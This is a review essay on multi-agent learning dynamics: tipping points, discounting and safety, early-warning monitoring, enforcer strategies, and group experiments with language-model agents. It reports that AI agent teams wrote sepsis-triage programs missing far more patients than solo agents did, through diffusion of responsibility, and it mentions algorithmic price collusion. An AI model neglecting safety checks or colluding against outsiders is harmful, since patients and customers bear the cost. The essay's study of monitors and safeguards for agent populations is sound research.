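Their results also show that caring about the future is not always enough to sustain cooperation. In a public goods game with groups of k agents, always cooperating is stable only if k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B), where γ is the discount factor and r_A and r_B are the factors that multiply contributions in the two states. With their values of 2.8 and 1.2, the limit is 4.4 for agents who hardly discount the future, so even they could not sustain cooperation in a group of five by always cooperating.

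Learners may also fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when it is stable. Geng and colleagues started their agents in defection, which remained an equilibrium in several of their games. The agents often escaped because they learned from small, noisy samples. In a stag hunt, smaller batches led to cooperation sooner, while large batches left the agents stuck in defection. This supports Barfuss and Meylahn's earlier finding about noise.

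### Why foresight does not guarantee safety

So far, more foresight has meant less risk of collapse, because the agents had much to lose and could avoid the risk entirely by cooperating. In an earlier model with a single agent, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, separated three standards that are easy to confuse:

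- A policy is **optimal** if no other policy brings more discounted reward from any state.
- It is **sustainable** if every state the agent eventually visits is worth at least some minimum acceptable value to the agent.
- It is **safe** if the agent eventually stays within a set of favourable states, here only the prosperous one.

In a prosperous environment, the agent can apply low pressure, which carries no risk, or high pressure, which usually brings a larger reward but may cause a collapse. A degraded environment gives no reward, and the agent has to apply low pressure until the environment recovers. All eight combinations of meeting or failing the three standards occurred, so meeting one never guarantees meeting another. This remained true when the agent did not discount the future.

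A numerical example shows how this can happen. Let high pressure pay 1 and low pressure 0.5, with a collapse chance of 0.1 per step under high pressure, a recovery chance of 0.2 and a minimum acceptable value of 0.3. The cautious policy is then worth 0.5 in the prosperous state. The risky policy compares as follows, with values expressed as an average reward per step:

| Discount factor | Value when prosperous | Value when degraded | Optimal | Sustainable | Safe |
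|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | No |

Greater foresight makes the risky policy sustainable by this definition, because the agent gives more weight to the recovery that follows each collapse. But the environment still keeps collapsing, and without discounting, the optimal policy leaves the agent in the degraded state a third of the time. If the minimum acceptable value were 0.7, this policy would still be optimal without discounting but would no longer be sustainable. A cautious policy can also be safe but unsustainable, because its value can fall below the acceptable minimum.

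Barfuss and colleagues call a policy safe only if it carries no risk of collapse, however small, so the risky policy is unsafe by definition. How often an optimiser would choose it is more informative. When they varied all the model's parameters evenly between 0 and 1, the third most common combination was a policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. They suggest that climate, fisheries and farming may be in the parameter range where this happens, based on rough estimates of how quickly these systems collapse and recover.

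A larger penalty for collapse makes caution optimal in more cases. But for any finite penalty, an agent that maximises expected reward will still take the risk if the probability of collapse is low enough. If a collapse is unacceptable, the agent needs a limit on what it may do as well as a high discount factor.

### From environmental models to the goals of AI agents

Barfuss does not appear to have recommended that developers give AI agents high discount factors. In his CWI slides, he wrote that "intelligent technology should also cooperate" and, separately, showed transitions that occur as agents become "more future-caring", but he did not connect the two. The PNAS article comes closer, arguing that tipping points and hysteresis are "highly likely" to occur in large multi-agent learning systems too, and that understanding them can help researchers design more cooperative algorithms. It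 gives no advice on what AI agents should value. Geng and colleagues present their conditions as a foundation for designing cooperative AI, but that is their conclusion about their own models.

The inference has a serious weakness. In the two-state model, foresight leads agents to cooperate because the collapse hurts those who cause it. If the damage fell only on bystanders, the agents would lose nothing and would defect at any discount factor. A farsighted AI agent protects only what its reward depends on. Foresight can also stabilise cooperation that nobody else wants, such as collusion between pricing algorithms, and it gives an agent with bad goals more reason to plan how to achieve them.

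One paper Barfuss co-authored does connect sustainability with AI safety. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019), Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues trained a single agent to manage simplified models of the climate and the economy. They cited the 2018 result as a reason not to maximise welfare, and instead rewarded the agent for keeping atmospheric carbon within set limits and economic output or consumption above a minimum.

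The agent found paths that an earlier study with another method had ruled out, but where it ended up depended on how the reward was defined. When it got 1 for each step within the limits and 0 otherwise, it sometimes steered into a fossil-fuel economy close to the limits, where it had to keep intervening forever and could no longer reach a secure state. When the reward was the distance from the limits, it always reached a renewable economy in the simpler of the two models.

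A high discount factor did not by itself make the agent act with foresight. In the more complex model, the discount factor was 0.96, yet partway through training the agent often did nothing between years 20 and 60 and broke the carbon limit after year 100. It learned to act early only after many more training runs.

Strnad and colleagues end by connecting their work to a problem in AI safety research, how a learning agent can explore without taking catastrophic actions. They argue that this problem "directly translates" to managing the Earth system without triggering tipping elements. Their own agent could learn from its failures because the simulation restarted each time the agent crossed a limit.

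## What the models imply for AI agents in use, and how far they apply

Nobody can restart a stock market or a power grid the way a researcher restarts a simulation, so anyone who runs learning agents in one has to notice trouble early or limit the damage. In the section Barfuss led, Hammond and colleagues propose several ways to do this as directions for research and regulation, but they have not tested them.

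### Safeguards for a whole population

The most concrete proposal is to pause the agents, or return them to earlier strategies, when the system crosses a threshold. A pause of this kind interrupted trading during the flash crash of 2010, which unfolded within about 15 minutes. The trading algorithms that contributed to the crash acted much faster than the people supervising them, and a pause gives those people time to respond. But it doesn't change the agents' strategies, so if those are causing the problem, the problem may return as soon as trading resumes.

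Barfuss's tipping model suggests why reverting strategies could work better. Because of hysteresis in the model, restoring the old conditions alone may not bring back lost cooperation, but restoring the agents' cooperative strategies as well can. The operator would still have to wait for the environment to recover, and the agents would soon defect again if their discount factor were below about 0.7.

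For the most important systems, Hammond and colleagues think regulators might also have to limit the size and frequency of agents' learning updates, or make developers synchronise or stagger them. Smaller updates do help in some models. In Barfuss's penalty game, for example, the Q-learners settled only at the lower learning rate. *AI-Farol* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes a similar pattern between a bar that adjusts its prices and customers who dislike crowds. The bar cuts its price after some quiet weeks, too many people come, and the disappointed ones then stay away. The bar registers only the lost revenue, so it cuts its price again. The two sides tend to approach an equilibrium if both learn slowly, but they may keep reacting to each other indefinitely if they learn fast.

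Slow learning does not always prevent oscillation, however. The agents in Goll and colleagues' experiment had a learning rate of just 0.01 and still ended up oscillating. Staggered updates could also backfire. They prevent all agents from changing their behavior at once, but each agent then adapts to partners whose behavior is temporarily fixed, which is roughly how the long lopsided phase in that experiment arose.

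Another option is to limit how many agents interact, through technical restrictions or a charge that rises with crowding. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work in which chaos becomes typical as the number of agents grows. They also mention learning rules that keep some quantity constant, which makes the dynamics more predictable, but nobody knows yet how well this works in large systems.

All of this requires somebody to monitor the whole population. Developers usually document a model with a "model card", which describes how they built a single system, how it performs and what it is for. The card is written before release, so it soon goes out of date if the system keeps learning. Hammond and colleagues point to "reward reports", which track what a learning system optimises and how it changes in use, and "ecosystem graphs", which map how models, data and products depend on one another.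 Such a map could show that thousands of seemingly different trading agents rely on the same few models. Those agents may have similar strategies and so all sell on the same signal.

### How slow recovery could give a warning

Barfuss and colleagues suggest that monitors use early-warning indicators, which rely on how a stable system responds to small disturbances. Suppose something pushes a group slightly away from its equilibrium, and each learning step leaves a fraction λ of the deviation. Halving the deviation takes one step at λ = 0.5, about 7 steps at λ = 0.9, and about 69 at λ = 0.99. As the group nears a tipping point where its equilibrium loses stability, λ approaches 1 and recovery becomes very slow, even if the group's average behaviour has hardly changed.

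Random disturbances also pile up, because a new one arrives before the last has faded. The same amount of noise produces about 38 times as much variance at λ = 0.99 as at λ = 0.5. An operator could therefore disturb the system slightly and time its recovery, or watch for larger and longer-lasting fluctuations. Barfuss and colleagues measured a related quantity, the time agents took to learn from random starting points. Someone would still have to show that the indicator works on a group of AI agents in use.

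There are several ways it could fail:

- Conditions may change about as fast as the agents learn, so the group tips before anyone can observe a slow recovery. Barfuss and colleagues expect more complex behaviour in this case.
- A large shock can push a group out of its basin of attraction even though conditions are nowhere near a tipping point. Nothing slows down beforehand.
- A group may look settled when it isn't, like the two pairs in the tipping model that stood almost still before moving to opposite outcomes.
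- Recovery may slow for a harmless reason, such as a lower learning rate, and set off a false alarm.

Timing matters as well. A warning that takes an hour of data to establish would have been useless in the flash crash.

### A remedy that one agent can apply alone

These safeguards mostly need an operator or regulator with power over all the agents. McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, developed a method that one agent can use without the other's agreement. Barfuss is one of the paper's eight authors. The agent, which they call an enforcer, looks for a strategy that ties the two agents' long-run payoffs together, whatever its partner does:

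a × enforcer's payoff + b × partner's payoff + c = 0

With a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, both agents get the same payoff, so a selfish partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's too.

Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, has this effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A partner that defects once gets 5. Tit-for-tat defects in the next round, so the partner has to cooperate and get 0 in that round to restore cooperation. Over the two rounds each agent gets 5, compared with 6 if the partner had kept cooperating.

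The enforcer learns such strategies from experience, including in games whose environment changes. After each round, it adjusts its strategy to come closer to meeting a mathematical condition on successive rounds, rather than to maximise its own reward. Meeting that condition guarantees the equation above. McAvoy and colleagues had it play the prisoner's dilemma against 100 random opponents in turn. By the end, the payoffs that any opponent could reach against it lay close to the line between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. In another game, agents could cooperate mildly, for 2 each, or fully, for 1.5 each. The enforcer gave its partner an incentive to cooperate mildly.

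The method needs a partner that pursues its own payoff and learns well enough to find the better outcome. In a game where rewards came only occasionally, some selfish learners failed to find it even though the enforcer had aligned their incentives. The enforcer also has to know its partner's rewards, because it uses them in its calculation. McAvoy and colleagues studied only pairs of agents in games that give neither a built-in advantage, and they do not claim to capture agents nearly as complex as self-driving cars. The method also doesn't protect outsiders. For example, two sellers whose profits rise and fall together have a good reason to raise prices at their customers' expense.

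### From small models to deployed agents

Barfuss's models mostly contain two agents and one or two states. Barfuss and colleagues expect tipping points and hysteresis in large systems too, since both already appear in the simplified equations, but they admit that the conditions for this are an open question. Their argument seems right, because it would be odd if an effect that two learners and two states can produce appeared in no larger system. But an operator can't use it to estimate how likely the effect is in a particular system. The argument also concerns large groups of reinforcement learners, so applying it to groups of language-model agents requires further extrapolation.

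Other models of language-model agents predict more stable behaviour. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes agents that exchange answers to a shared question, where each agent is correct, uncertain or hallucinating. Under what it calls reasonable conditions, the share of agents in each category approaches the same stable value from any starting point, so the group has no competing equilibria and therefore no hysteresis.

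This model uses a mean-field equation, which describes the average behaviour of a very large population, and such equations may not fit real agents either. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a different mean-field theory, about whether populations respond smoothly to incentives. In all 72 runs, the agents varied too little for the theory to apply. Barfuss's equations average over chance events in individual agents' learning, so this result is not direct evidence against them. But it does show that a mathematically sound theory can fail to describe any population tested so far.

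A more basic objection is that many deployed language models do not learn while they interact. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Barfuss's equations describe agents whose strategies change with reward, so they do not directly describe these models.

The model's behaviour can still change with what it reads. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), each agent gets a prompt describing its last three interactions and chooses its next move accordingly. Developers also retrain models, sometimes on text that other models produced, and users switch to agents that have served them better. Retraining and switching are usually much slower than a conversation between agents, and people control them, so operators may find them easier to pause or stagger.

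Memory alone may be enough to produce tipping points. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) summarises experiments by Ashery and colleagues (2025), in which groups of language-model agents formed shared conventions on their own and a committed minority could tip a group into a new convention. It also describes such simulations as still unreliable because the agents behave inconsistently. The experiments support Barfuss's expectation that groups of AI agents can tip, but they don't show that his equations predict when this will happen.

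There is even less evidence of chaos. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in February 2025, and there still appears to be no published case among interacting frontier agents. *Chaos in reason* (2026) applies the mathematics of chaos only to the reasoning of a single language model. Chaos among agents would also be hard to establish, because its strict definition covers only systems without randomness, and language models usually pick their words partly at random. If two identical groups of agents come to behave differently, chance alone may explain it.

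### Experiments with groups of language-model agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between safety and cost.

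With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator could not have predicted either result from tests of single agents.

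Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained less in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective measure was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead who could change any part of the program.

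This is good evidence that a group can fail where a single agent does not, at least for the Claude models in the study. It provides little evidence about learning dynamics, because each team did its task once and nothing it learned carried over to another run.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different user. Across 77 scenarios in four environments, they compared teams of these agents against a coordinator, a single agent that acts for all the users. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message one another, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

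| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and coordinators honoured a user's special request about twice as often as teams did. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the request, but it had received the message before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The request was honoured in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the rule.

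Larger teams also did worse with the computing budget. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. This doesn't support a limit on the number of agents, because the theory predicts instability and these agents stalled. The failures were not inevitable, since better instructions raised the clinic teams above their coordinators, to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5.

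These agents had competing interests, so the experiment is closer to Barfuss's social dilemmas than the sepsis work is. They also reacted to one another within an episode. But every episode started afresh, so these results also support only the general claim.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) came closer to testing mutual adaptation. Sixteen agents each had four rounds to submit one job to either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In one test, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A, the ten it rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A.

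When Ezaki and colleagues hid these counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again and the groups finished sooner. Leaving a crowded server is sensible for one agent, but it fails when all the agents do it at once. This result supports part of the specific claim, because the swings came from agents responding over time to one another's behaviour. The weights stayed fixed, so the result isn't evidence about learned strategies, and four rounds are too few to tell a lasting cycle from a brief overreaction.

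Making the agents less alike helped in a later test, in which nine agents had one round left and the servers could complete eight jobs in total. After learning that server A had recovered from a failure, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol all chose it and completed six jobs. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, the average rose to 7.25. When all nine got the same number, the average was 5.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, however, kept choosing A whatever number they got.

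A small difference between agents also helped Barfuss's learners discover turn-taking. An operator who runs many copies of one model may therefore be able to prevent some crowding onto the same option simply by giving the copies different inputs.
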